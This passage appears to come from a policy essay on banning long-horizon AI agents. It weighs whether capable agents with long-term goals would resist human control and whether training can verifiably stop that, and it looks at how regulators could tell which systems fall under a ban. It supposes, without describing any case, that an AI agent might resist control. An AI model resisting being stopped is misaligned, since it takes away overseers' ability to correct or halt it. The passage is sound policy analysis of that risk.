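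The strength of the case for a ban depends on whether a very capable agent with a long-term goal would resist control, and whether safety training could prevent that. If training can reliably produce agents that plan for months and still stop when told to, a ban would give up a great deal for little benefit. The argument about testing becomes much stronger if nobody can verify that training has produced such agents.

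A regulator would also have to decide which systems meet the definition. A developer might prompt a general language model with a year-long goal, even though nobody had trained it on tasks longer than a day. Another developer might truthfully report that it rewards each command for one hour's results, but also compare versions each month in a way that favours plans that succeed weeks later. In both cases, the regulator would need to examine how the developer selects and deploys the system, as well as the written objective.
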